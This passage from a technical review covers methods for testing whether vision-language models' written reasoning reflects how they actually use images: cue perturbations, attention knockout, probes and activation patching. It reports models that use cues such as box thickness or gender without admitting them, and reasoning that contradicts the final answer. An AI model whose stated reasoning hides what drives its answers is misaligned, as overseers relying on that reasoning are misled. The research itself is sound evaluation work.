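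They then took the pairs counted in $a$ and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or left it out. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, admitted to cues far more often than the others, whose rate was effectively zero. But even they showed the gap between text and images noted earlier, and practically never admitted to using the thickness of a box or the left-right position of an object. (An honest model would not score 100% either. In the invented example, about six of the 20 pairs would be chance changes, and there would be nothing to admit.)

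The contrast was starker in two further sets of photographs. In the first, the task was to tell whether a bird was a water bird or a land bird, and the background was sometimes misleading. All 12 models did worse when the background didn't match the bird, and their reasoning cited the background in 41% to 94% of the relevant cases. In the second, the task was to tell whether a celebrity was blond, and most of the blond people were women. Eleven models did 2 to 10 percentage points worse on blond men and on women who weren't blond. In 1% of cases, one model's reasoning included the fact that it had used gender. The other models' reasoning never did, although many mentioned the person's gender.

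Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention the cues they use when using them seems reasonable. That would fit both results, but the blond-hair result is weaker evidence because it compares different photographs, not two versions of the same one. The photographs of blond men may simply be harder to judge. If so, some of the models did not use the cue that their reasoning left out. The thick-box result is better evidence that models omit cues they use, because the images in each pair were otherwise identical.

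Text cues also had more influence than image cues in a medical setting. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered the text and images of chest X-ray questions. They graded six models' explanations on clinical fidelity, attribution (whether the explanation credits what influenced the answer) and whether the confidence of the tone was justified. Proprietary models averaged 25.0% on attribution and open models 1.4%, even though some open models matched the proprietary ones on accuracy. The gap on fidelity was small, at 36.1% against 31.7%. Mentioning a planted cue didn't guarantee that the rest of the explanation fitted the image.

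Because an automatic evaluator produced these scores, Moll and colleagues also had four radiologists grade explanations. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The evaluator's agreement with the radiologists was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for tone. All three values fall within the range of agreement among the radiologists. For tone, this means only that the radiologists hardly agreed with each other either. The attribution gap is the most reliable result because the evaluator and the radiologists agreed most on attribution.

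### Grading each statement about the image

So far the experimenter has looked for one detail in the reasoning. A longer chain may make a dozen claims about a picture, and Uppaal and colleagues grade them all with the step-by-step check described earlier. Their judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, writes its own detailed description of the image before it labels any sentence. If perception sentences are those that describe the image, the unfaithful perception rate is

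$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}.$$

For ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the rate was 8.4% on a set of difficult visual questions. Uppaal and colleagues then had a second model check each sentence as ThinkLite-VL wrote it and prompt it to rewrite any sentence flagged as wrong. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, the rate fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, the rate fell to 2.1% but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so truer descriptions did not reliably produce better answers.

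On 300 examples, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.93 for telling perception from inference, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.69 for whether a perception sentence was faithful. Claude 3.7, as a checker, reproduced Claude 4's verdicts on unfaithful sentences with an F1 score of 97.8 out of 100, which isn't comparable with the human agreement figures. Models from the same family probably make some of the same mistakes, so part of the fall to 1.7% may come from Claude 3.7 removing the sentences that Claude 4 would mark as unfaithful, whether or not they are. Shared mistakes are also a problem when the judge resembles the model under test. If both misread a dim traffic light as red, the judge will mark the false description as faithful.

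Changing the judge is an easy way to check how much the scores depend on it. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-235B both to choose which details to edit and to judge the results. When they replaced it with GPT-5.2 in both roles and kept the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined score fell from 0.61 to 0.53. Replacing the image editor changed the score by about 0.01. For comparison, five runs of an unchanged set-up had a standard deviation of 0.036.

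A more direct check is to plant errors at known locations. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) replaces one true visual detail in a piece of reasoning with a plausible false one, such as a wrong count, and adjusts the later text so that the error can't be detected from the words alone. The judge sees this reasoning with the original picture and with a picture edited to make the false detail true. If it compares the words with the image, it should reject the reasoning for the original picture and accept it for the edited one. A judge can fail because it ignores the image or because the detail is too small for it to see, so the experimenter should also check that it can read the detail.

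Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, avoid some of these difficulties by showing the model 3,000 pairs of original and edited pictures and asking for the differences in each pair. Because they made the edits (a changed colour, a missing object, a moved object), they know the right answer without a judge. General knowledge is little help in guessing what changed.

Lv and colleagues tested 12 models. GLM-4.5V noticed that the pictures differed in 92.5% of cases, but scored only 58.3% for reasoning that matched the actual differences. They call this "seeing but lying", but the low reasoning score may mostly reflect differences that the model never found. Noticing that something has changed is much easier than finding up to five changes, and GLM-4.5V named only 57.2% of the kinds of object that had changed.

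They also asked about each pair twice, once whether the pictures were the same and once whether they were different, and counted contradictions. As the changes became harder to see, the contradiction rate rose from 5.0% to 22.8% for GPT-4o and from 16.5% to 37.5% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. It fell for several open models, including InternVL2.5-8B, which dropped from 32.5% to 12.5%. A model that can't see the change at all can say the pictures are the same both times without contradicting itself, so a lower rate need not mean better reasoning.

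### Putting a false statement into the reasoning

None of these checks can detect when the model describes the red light accurately in its reasoning but the description has no effect on its answer. To test for that, the experimenter keeps the image the same and edits the written reasoning.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) began the model's reasoning with a false claim about the image and let the model continue. In an example from the supplementary material, they restate a question about the number of chairs and then falsely claim that the image shows five. They tested five open reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained by reinforcement learning, on five sets of mostly spatial questions.

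Accuracy fell substantially. In two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the probability of the correct option dropped close to zero. The written reasoning clearly affected these models' answers, and they seldom used the image to correct it.

Other models stayed accurate, but often their reasoning supported the wrong option instead of correcting the false claim. Zhao and colleagues used a judge model to compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer, and found that the models that best resisted the false opening were also the most inconsistent. Three different judges agreed unanimously on 89% to 94% of cases, and comparing two texts is easier than comparing text with a picture. The inconsistency also appeared without a planted claim. In one published example, a model counted one curtain, checked its count, concluded that there was one, and then correctly answered "2".

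In such cases the written reasoning evidently didn't determine the answer. The answers of SpaceR, one of the resistant models, seem to depend largely on its initial interpretation of the image and question. Its probability for the correct option under normal conditions predicted very well which answers would survive a false opening, with a score of 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Vision-R1 the score was 0.637.

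A model may recover from a false claim without looking at the image again. When Zhao and colleagues added "but I think" after the false claim, accuracy improved a great deal. But when they planted a true claim, which raised accuracy, adding a disclaimer lowered it. The extra words seem to work partly as a signal to reverse course, whatever the image contains. Any test of this kind also needs true statements in the same wording, or a model that contradicts everything will appear to be checking the image. *MIRA* (2026), which trains models to correct deceptive descriptions, reports that false corrections became more common on one set of mathematical questions, a related side effect.

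Four closed models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy, and their answers matched their reasoning much more often. The comparison isn't quite fair, because outsiders can't write directly into a closed model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues instead told these models in the prompt to start from the false text. A model may well be less likely to accept false text from a user than false text in its own reasoning, and newer models may behave differently again.

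The false openings also have a weakness. "There are five chairs" is one of the answer options, so a model that follows it may only be repeating a suggested answer. A better test would plant a false fact from which the model still has to work out the answer, such as five chairs when the question is whether six guests can sit down. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) plants a false object or place in the reasoning of video models and classifies what they write next. A model may accept the falsehood, waver, ignore it without comment, reject it by pointing to the video, or start repeating itself. Only explicit rejection is good evidence that the model compared the text with the visual input. Even then, the rest of the reasoning may not change, since *MIRA* describes models that correct their description of the image but continue with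 the reasoning built on the old one.

The false statement can come from the user instead. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for reasoning that shifts towards a user's mistaken belief. One sign is that the model changes its description of the image to fit the belief. Another is that the model reaches the right answer from the image, then switches to the user's answer without citing anything new.

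Changing the image and the words together makes it possible to compare their influence. In the traffic example, the experimenter shows a red or a green light and starts the reasoning with "The light is red" or "The light is green". Suppose the probabilities of answering "stop" are these (the figures are invented):

| | "The light is red" | "The light is green" |
|---|---|---|
| **Red light in the image** | 0.95 | 0.40 |
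| **Green light in the image** | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Switching only the image changes the probability by 0.25 or 0.35, an average of 0.30. Switching only the sentence changes it by 0.55 or 0.65, an average of 0.60. This model's answer depends on both, but twice as much on the sentence.

However, the experimenter still wrote the sentence, and Balasubramanian and colleagues object that planted text puts a model in a situation it doesn't normally encounter. If the model had written its own reasoning, it might have described the light correctly every time, or settled on an answer before describing the light.

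## Finding when during the reasoning the image is needed

An experimenter can also let the model write its own reasoning and block its access to the image partway through. If the answers stay as accurate as before, what the model had already processed and written by that point was enough. Blocking access at different points shows when the image matters.

Many researchers begin by measuring the share of attention that each new token gives to the image tokens, which is easier than measuring when the image is needed. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tracked this share while Vision-R1, one of the models misled by false openings, worked on a mathematics problem with a diagram. The share dropped to almost nothing, which they call visual forgetting. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) found a similar curve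 in eight models on four sets of questions. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept growing. The highest attention to the image in any layer or attention head also declined.

### Why low attention does not mean the image is unused

Part of the decline is arithmetic, because attention weights add up to one and every word the model writes takes some of that total. Suppose there are 500 image tokens and 100 question tokens, and each new token spreads its attention evenly. The image gets 83% of the attention at the start, 50% after 400 tokens of reasoning and 25% after 1,400, even though each image token still gets as much attention as any other token.

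The model may also need the image for only a few words. In a long answer about coloured shapes, the words "green" and "red" might depend on the image while the other words follow from the text. Attention to the image would then look negligible when averaged over the whole answer.

High attention is not a reliable sign of use either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, give the example of a picture with a red mug and a clock. When first asked what is on the table, the model attends to the mug, but a later question asks for the time. In 200 real conversations about images, they measured how much attention each region received during the first question, then made one region at a time unreadable and checked how much the later answers suffered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rank correlation between a region's attention and the harm from losing it was −0.103, where 1 would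 be perfect agreement. Later answers were worse when they kept the most-attended regions than when they kept random ones. In 152 of 200 cases, the most attention went to the first region in the sequence, and it still went to the first position when they flipped the picture.

Their test concerns later questions rather than later words in the same answer. *ReMAP* (2026) takes a finished piece of reasoning, runs the model over the same text with the image's patches shuffled, and measures how much the probabilities for each next token change. The average divergence fell from 0.0320 to 0.0039 over the course of the reasoning, so the image's influence on the next word shrinks. This does not show whether the final answer would be right without the image. To test that, the experimenter has to block access to the image and count correct answers.

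### Blocking the image partway through

Attention knockout does this in five steps:

1. Run the model normally on a set of questions and record its accuracy.
2. Run the same questions again, up to a chosen point in the answer.
3. From that point on, add $-\infty$ to the attention score between each new token and each image token. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the image tokens get no weight, and the softmax shares out all the attention among the text tokens.
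4. Leave everything else alone, including the cached states of the question and of the words already written.
5. Let the model finish, and compare the accuracies.

The knockout loss is

$$\Delta_{\text{KO}} = A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{KO}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline accuracy and $A_{\text{KO}}$ the accuracy under knockout.

The experimenter can block the question tokens, the answer tokens or both from attending to the image. If the question tokens are blocked in both runs, the loss measures only what the answer tokens were still getting from the image.

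Step 4 leaves in place any information the question tokens have already taken from the image, so a loss of zero doesn't show that the model answered without using the image. The loss may also be zero because changes in both directions cancel out, and a small sample can miss a real effect. Even if none of 85 answers changed, the true rate of change could be as high as 4.2% at the 95% confidence level.

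### Direct answers and step-by-step answers

Osaka and colleagues used knockout to compare two ways of answering. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B pictures of six or seven coloured shapes and asked how many had a given colour. In one condition the model gave only the answer, and in the other it reasoned for up to 120 words first.

When the model answered directly, blocking the answer tokens from attending to the image didn't reduce accuracy. Blocking the question tokens did, unless the block applied only above roughly layer 44 of 64. So by the end of the question, the model already had the image information it needed for a short answer.

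The model needed the image while it was writing step-by-step answers. On an initial set of 50 pictures, blocking access to the image from the start of the answer lowered the score by 24 or 28 points, depending on how the software grouped the computations. Blocking it after 32 tokens lowered the score about two thirds as much as blocking it after the first token, and after 64 tokens the drop was small.

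The same contrast appeared when Osaka and colleagues asked the model to count objects of one kind in a photograph. Reasoning was no more accurate than answering directly, and it did worse when the image was blocked. Writing out the steps evidently required visual detail that answering directly didn't. The instruction to reason did not cause the loss by itself, because the loss disappeared when the model received that instruction but had to begin its reply with the answer. But the two kinds of answer also differ in length and amount of computation, so they don't attribute the difference to reasoning as such.

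Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, reached a compatible result by a different method. They removed the image tokens above a chosen layer for the entire response. This hurt captions much more than one-token answers. Scoring may explain part of this difference, since a caption can go wrong in more ways than a single letter. But when they removed the image after only a few layers, models also got fewer final answers right if they wrote out a chain of reasoning first than if they answered directly, and both kinds of response were scored the same way. Because the image is missing from those layers throughout the response, this method can't show when the model needed it.

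### What changes once the colours are in the text

If step-by-step answers need the image because they need the colours, putting the colours into the text should remove that need. Osaka and colleagues tested this by adding a list of the objects to the question. When the list gave each object's colour, shape and position, knockout caused no loss at any point they tried, although the list didn't state the count. When they left out the colours, or replaced the list with unrelated text of the same length, the loss remained.

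They then used the two-question task with the yellow star, in which the first answer names a quadrant and the second counts the objects of one colour in it. They wrote three versions of the first answer themselves. The first version gave only the quadrant. The second also listed the objects in it, such as "a blue square, a red triangle, and a red square". The third had the same number of tokens as the second but replaced each colour with "visible". Only the version with colours brought the loss close to zero, so neither a correct first answer nor a longer one was enough.

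In these tests the experimenters supplied the colours. To see what happens when the model writes them itself, they gave the short first reply and timed the knockout separately for each response. They tested one knockout just before the model wrote the first colour it needed, and another once the text contained enough to work out the count.

| Could the question tokens read the image? | Loss before the colours | Loss after the colours |
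|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 points (96 responses) | 0.0 points (85 responses) |
| No | 29.0 points (93 responses) | 1.4 points (72 responses) |

The right-hand column has fewer responses because some never reached the stage of stating the colours. The pattern held in a comparison limited to images whose responses reached both stages.

A loss before the colours might just mean that knockout easily disrupts the model at that point. Osaka and colleagues checked this by swapping stored image states, a form of activation patching. They made a second picture by recolouring objects in the relevant quadrant of the original so that the correct count changed. Partway through the model's answer to the original picture, they replaced the image tokens' cached keys and values in every layer with those from the second picture, and left all the text states unchanged.

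Swapping in the second picture's states before the model had written the colours shifted its answers towards that picture's count. No such shift appeared when the swap came after the colours. Swapping in states from the same picture left every token unchanged in every response checked. Recolouring an object in a different quadrant lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. General disruption would not shift answers towards one particular number, so the model was using the content of the image tokens before it wrote the colours.

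### The same words with a different history

The fixed-prefix replay shows that an experimenter can't, in general, tell from the text so far whether the model still needs the image. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a response and made the model continue from them twice, once when the question tokens had access to the image and once when they didn't. They recomputed the internal states each time, so the same text had different internal states behind it. In half of the runs, they then blocked access to the image from token 65 onwards.

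| Source of the 64 tokens | Could the question tokens read the image in the replay? | Accuracy without knockout | Accuracy with knockout | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response written with question access | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Same text | No | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Response written without question access | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| Same text | No | 69% | 33% | 36 |

With the same 64 tokens written, the loss was 8 points larger in one comparison and 20 points larger in the other when the question tokens hadn't attended to the image. Some visual information is therefore in the internal states and not in the words. The experiment doesn't identify which states hold it.

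The size of the 36-point loss is weak evidence of how much visual information the model had left, because the model repeatedly made the same mistake. Of the 67 wrong answers in that cell, 43 came with a claim that the quadrant contained only the object from the first question. The correct counts were 0, 1 and 2, about equally often, so a model that always gave the same number would score 33% or 34%. The 8-point difference comes from cells well above that score, but it is based on 100 images, and its 95% interval is 1 to 15 points.

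Osaka and colleagues list further limits. They showed the before-and-after results and the swap in one model, on artificial pictures. Their rule for deciding when the colours are in the text uses the true colours. They developed it on the same set of images, and nobody independent checked its labels. The later cut also comes further into the response, when the model may be closer to an answer for other reasons. A second model, InternVL3-14B, showed several of the same patterns, but the effect of blocking the question tokens appeared only at the start of its answers. Cutting a model's access also puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it may rely on routes it wouldn't normally use.

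### Longer reasoning and harder questions

Counting coloured shapes takes a few sentences. Sammani and Deligiannis tried longer reasoning on standard benchmarks, deleting every image token from the key-value cache after 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens. These are the accuracies of the largest Qwen model they tested, Qwen3-VL-32B:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Deleted at 50 | At 100 | At 200 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
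| WeMath (mathematics) | 74.3% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| MMStar (mixed) | 62.3% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 75.7% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

They conclude that the image becomes largely dispensable around token 200. The right-hand columns make that conclusion look stronger than it is, because the scores include responses that had finished before the deletion. If one response in ten is still running at token 300, and half of those go wrong without the image, average accuracy falls by only five points. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote 109 tokens on average, so deleting the image at token 200 can have affected few of its answers. But on LogicVista, the 32B model still lost four points when the image was deleted at token 300, so some long solutions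 apparently still depended on it. Testers should report the loss among affected responses separately. They should also choose when to delete the image based on what the model has written, as Osaka and colleagues did, because token 100 may come before the key facts in one response and after them in another.

A stricter version of the test also removes the image information that the model's internal states for the text had absorbed. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran this test on QVQ-72B-Preview using mathematics problems with images, after discarding the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from text alone. They cut the model's reasoning off partway, cleared the cache and had the model reread its own text without the image before finishing. The model scored 43.1% with the image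 throughout and 40.9% when the image was removed halfway through. Removing the image early lowered the score by about 20 points.

This seems to conflict with the fixed-prefix replay, where the hidden states mattered. But many responses in the replay had not yet stated the colours after 64 tokens, whereas a model halfway through a long solution has probably written down most of what it needs from the diagram. The two experiments also used different models and tasks.

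Less dependence on the image may be a problem. Tian and colleagues stopped three reasoning models at successive commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off, and on two benchmarks that require close attention to the image it fell more than two points from its peak. Of Vision-R1's errors, 55% were misreadings of the image, and in a substantial share of these the model had given the right answer at an earlier stopping point. That share is hard to interpret because each extra stop gives the model another chance to be right by luck. Five independent guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time, although successive answers from one model aren't independent.

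Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to visual forgetting, because accuracy rose by about 1.5 points when they inserted the image again at four places in the reasoning. But the gain might have nothing to do with forgetting, because the inserted copies come after the question. The model can therefore use the question when it processes them, which it couldn't do with the original image tokens.

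### Does the text carry the information, or had the model already decided?

Suppose a model has written that a quadrant holds a green circle and a red square, and blocking the image no longer affects its count of green objects. The model may now be counting from its own text, or it may have settled on "1" before it mentioned any colours, in which case the count didn't depend on the description. Knockout gives the same result either way, and Osaka and colleagues say their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

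There is good evidence that models often settle on an answer early in their reasoning. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, stopped 18 models after each step of reasoning and measured the probability of each answer option. When the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B was right, it reached its final answer after 1.3 steps on average, and in at least half of those cases before it had written anything. The version trained to reason took 4.8 steps. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also reports that many models commit to an answer prematurely, across many datasets.

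However, many answers do change during reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues gave the reasoning version 436 geometry and other mathematics problems. Its answer changed from wrong before reasoning to right afterwards on 185 problems, and from right to wrong on 5. For those 190 problems, at least, the model had not fixed its answer at the outset, though some of the early errors may have come from making it answer without the reasoning it was trained to do. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) reports that its models could make the separate visual judgements without reasoning but had trouble combining them. The combined answer became available during the reasoning, often before it ended. A late knockout could then be harmless because the answer was already settled, even though the model had used the text to settle it.

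The evidence that models can reason from the text they have already written is stronger on harder problems. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, found that deleting the image after about 200 tokens had almost no effect on accuracy. But when they stopped the reasoning at 300 tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell by 11.3 points on WeMath and 7.4 on LogicVista. Both interventions affect only responses that are still running, so short responses can't explain the difference. The model still needed to reason after token 300, but could apparently do most of that reasoning without the image. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost no accuracy when stopped at the same point, so it may have decided on its answer early.

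In another test, a separate language model received the written reasoning without the image and usually answered about as accurately as the original model. This is weaker evidence, because the separate model can simply copy the answer if the reasoning states it.

Two experiments put the facts in the text before the question, so the model could not have already decided on its answer. In one, Osaka and colleagues asked how many objects had a given colour after the model's first reply had listed the colours. In the other, Chen and colleagues chose two facts from each of 80 images and had the assistant's text state only one of them. They then made the image unreadable and asked about both. The stated fact was recoverable from the text, and having it there greatly reduced the value of the image in 79 of the 80 cases. The unstated fact left no reliable trace, even though the model had seen it.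 Written facts can therefore replace the image, but neither experiment shows that the model relies on them when it writes them after reading the question and might already have an answer.

*VAttnPO* (2026) tests reasoning of that kind by blocking later tokens from reading 15% of the reasoning tokens, chosen by a weight based on attention to the relevant parts of the image. This lowered the probability of the model's own answer considerably more than blocking other tokens at similar positions did (a standardised difference of 0.85), so the later text depended on those words. But the image was still available, and some of the chosen words may have stated a conclusion instead of a visual fact.

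An experiment to separate the two readings would block the image and the written description together. The experimenter lets the model describe the objects, stops it before it starts to work out the answer, and compares four conditions:

| Blocked from that point on | If the text carries the information | If the answer was already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Normal accuracy | Normal accuracy |
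| The image | Normal accuracy | Normal accuracy |
| The description | Little loss, if the model can read the image again | Normal accuracy |
| Both | Accuracy falls towards guessing | Normal accuracy |

Only the last row, where image and text are both blocked, clearly distinguishes them, so blocking the image alone is not enough. Chen and colleagues blocked both between turns of a conversation, and the same design would work within a single answer.

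The question should require further reasoning after the description, such as "What is three times the number of green objects, minus the number of red ones?" Otherwise the model may work out the answer as it writes the last colour. In another run, the experimenter should block the same number of words describing shapes, since blocking any text might hurt the model's performance. If the question tokens picked up the colours directly from the image, the model could also recompute the answer from those tokens, so the experimenter should block their access to the image from the start.

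Changing "green" to "red" in the description would be simpler than blocking the description, but the false openings showed that a planted statement can override an answer the model would otherwise have given. Blocking avoids this because it adds no conflicting statement. It would also help to ask for an immediate answer before the description begins, and to analyse the responses where that early answer matches the final one separately from those where it doesn't. The text may well carry the information in one group and make no difference in the other.

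## Finding the information inside the model and testing whether it matters

Blocking access to some tokens can show that a model relies on them, but not which facts they hold. Researchers look for a particular fact by training a linear probe on the model's internal states, then change those states to test whether the answer depends on that fact.

### Training a probe

Suppose an experimenter has 2,000 dashcam photographs, half with a red light and half with a green one. The experimenter runs the model on each photograph with the same question and saves one internal state, such as the vector $h$ for the last question token at layer 20. The model itself stays unchanged. Training only adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ of a small classifier,

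$$p(\text{red} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

If the classifier gets the colour right for photographs outside its training set, the state contains the colour in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A state vector has thousands of entries, so a probe can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the traffic light. Three controls deal with the most common ones:

- The experimenter shuffles the colour labels and retrains the probe, to see what score it reaches when there is nothing to find. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports 1,000 such retrainings for each probe and compares the real score with the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.
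- A second probe trains on runs with the same questions but blank pictures. If it does equally well, the wording gave the colour away.
- All photographs of one junction go either into the training set or into the test set. Otherwise the probe may recognise the junction and reproduce its label.

Marks drawn on a picture can leak the answer too. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) asked models to match a marked point in one picture to one of four in another. For InternVL3.5-8B, comparing the internal states at the marked points gave the right match in 80.4% of cases, and still did in 78.0% when everything except the marks was turned grey. Zhang therefore used pictures without marks for the main comparison.

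A low probe score is harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* uses probes on averaged features and warns that information may be present even where the probes do no better than the shuffled reference. Averaging over a whole picture can easily hide a detail that fills only a few patches.

### A fact that the model holds and does not use

A hypothetical model has an internal state of only two numbers. The first is 1 for a red light and −1 for a green one. The second is 1 if the question's wording suggests stopping and −1 if it suggests driving on. The model answers "stop" whenever the second number is positive.

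| Light | Wording suggests | State | Probe's result | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stop | (1, 1) | Red | Stop |
| Red | Drive on | (1, −1) | Red | Drive on |
| Green | Stop | (−1, 1) | Green | Stop |
| Green | Drive on | (−1, −1) | Green | Drive on |

A probe with weights (1, 0) identifies the light every time, yet changing the first number would never change the model's answer. If the wording agreed with the light in 90% of the photographs, the model would be right 90% of the time, and a tester who had only the probe's results and the model's accuracy might conclude that the model used the light.

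Zhang found something similar in a real model. The first picture contained four squiggles, one of them labelled as the reference, and the second contained the same four in new positions, labelled A to D. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the copy of the reference 41% of the time, where chance is 25%. A probe on the state from which the model produces its answer identified the copy 64% of the time. Probes of this kind scored at most 31.5% on grey pictures. The gap between probe and model was still 21 points after Zhang refitted the model's four letter probabilities to correct for any bias towards certain letters.

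Zhang then edited that state, removing the component the probe relied on or making it two or four times larger. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than it did after equally large edits in random directions.

That null result would also occur if the layer barely affected the output. To check this, Zhang pushed the same state strongly towards a letter the model had not chosen. This switched 2.8% to 3.8% of the answers on the drawn shapes, while random pushes switched at most 0.4%. So the layer does affect the output, but weakly, and the test could have missed a modest effect. The model may also hold the same information at other positions or in later layers.

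The gap between a probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers depends heavily on what the probe receives. If the experimenter supplies the locations of the shapes, comparing the states there matches the squiggles perfectly, even at the output of the image encoder, because the two copies are identical pixel for pixel. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) used a readout with supplied locations. According to Zhang, it reached 74.2% for Qwen3-VL-2B, against 29.0% for the model's answers. Zhang's own probe, which receives only the state at the answer position, reached 36% for that model, against 31% for its answers. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the supplied locations probably account for most of the larger gap.

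### Swapping states between two pictures

Activation patching doesn't require the experimenter to know how the model encodes a fact. It uses two pictures that differ in one fact, with the same question about each. Say a cat sits to the left of a dog in the first picture and to the right in the second:

1. Run the model on the second picture and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the first picture, but at a chosen layer replace the states of a chosen group of tokens with the saved ones.
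3. Let the rest of the computation proceed, and see whether the answer moves from "left" to "right".

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the move with a restoration score. It follows the probability of the second picture's answer, here "right". If that probability is $p_1$ when the model sees the first picture, $p_2$ when it sees the second and $p_{\text{patched}}$ after the swap,

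$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}.$$

If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.04 for the first picture, 0.96 for the second and 0.50 after patching, the score is $0.46/0.92 = 0.5$.

If the average score is 0.5, half of the pairs may have switched completely and the other half not at all, or every pair may have moved halfway because the unpatched tokens still carried the first picture's answer. In the second case, patching both groups of tokens together should bring the score close to 1. A score can also be low because the probability went to a third answer. In one of Salazar and colleagues' tests, the patched model ranked the correct position above the other three candidates in all 400 cases, but the restoration score was only 0.08 because the model preferred words outside those four, such as "center". When the prompt listed the permitted answers, the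 score rose to 0.80.

The effect of patching also depends on the layer. In questions like the cat-and-dog one, patching the image tokens in early layers changes the answer, but patching them in later layers has no effect, since the information has by then moved to the text tokens. The image tokens may therefore have contributed to the answer even if patching them at a late layer gives a score of zero.

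Salazar and colleagues' pairs of drawn shapes differed in only one respect, but for photographs they mirrored the whole picture or paired it with a picture of a different object, so the patch transferred other differences too. They also kept only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly, so the results may not apply to errors.

### Two routes to the answer

The model produces the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt. As in the yellow-star example, visual information can reach that token directly from the image tokens or through the question's tokens.

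Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found evidence for the route through the question's tokens by studying requests such as "describe the image". Although these words contain no information about the picture, the models stored information about the whole image in the internal states for those words.

Salazar and colleagues compared the routes by patching Qwen3-VL-4B. They replaced the states of the text tokens in every layer with those from a run on the second picture, so that the text tokens and image tokens implied different answers. When the model was asked to name an object, its answer followed the image tokens for 100% of drawn shapes and 96.7% of photographs. When it was asked how two objects were placed relative to each other, its answer followed the text tokens for 98.0% of drawings and 91.4% of photographs. When it was asked where a single object was in the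 picture, its answer followed the image tokens for all drawings but the text tokens for 89.9% of photographs.

The prompt can also change the route. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, object naming shifted towards the text route, but rewording the question without changing the task made no difference. They suggest that direct access is enough for looking up an attribute, while comparing and combining depend on the text tokens. If so, integration happens largely at the question's tokens, though they leave open whether it amounts to reasoning. All of these answers were single words, so the routes may differ during longer reasoning.

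The patching result is also slightly weaker than it first appears. The two groups of tokens contradicted each other, so the test shows only which group had more influence when they conflicted. In an ordinary run they agree, and the group with less influence might still contribute.

### When one route takes over from another

Salazar and colleagues also blocked each route in turn with attention knockout. The table shows the change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, in percentage points.

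| Task | Usual route, by patching | Last token can't read image | Text tokens can't read image | Last token can't read text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object, drawings | Direct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object, photographs | Direct | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relative position, drawings | Text | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relative position, photographs | Text | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Position in picture, drawings | Direct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
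| Position in picture, photographs | Text | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

In the top row, blocking any single route had no effect, even though the model needs the picture to name a drawn object (it scores 24.5% without it). This was true even of the direct route, which patching had identified as the one in use.

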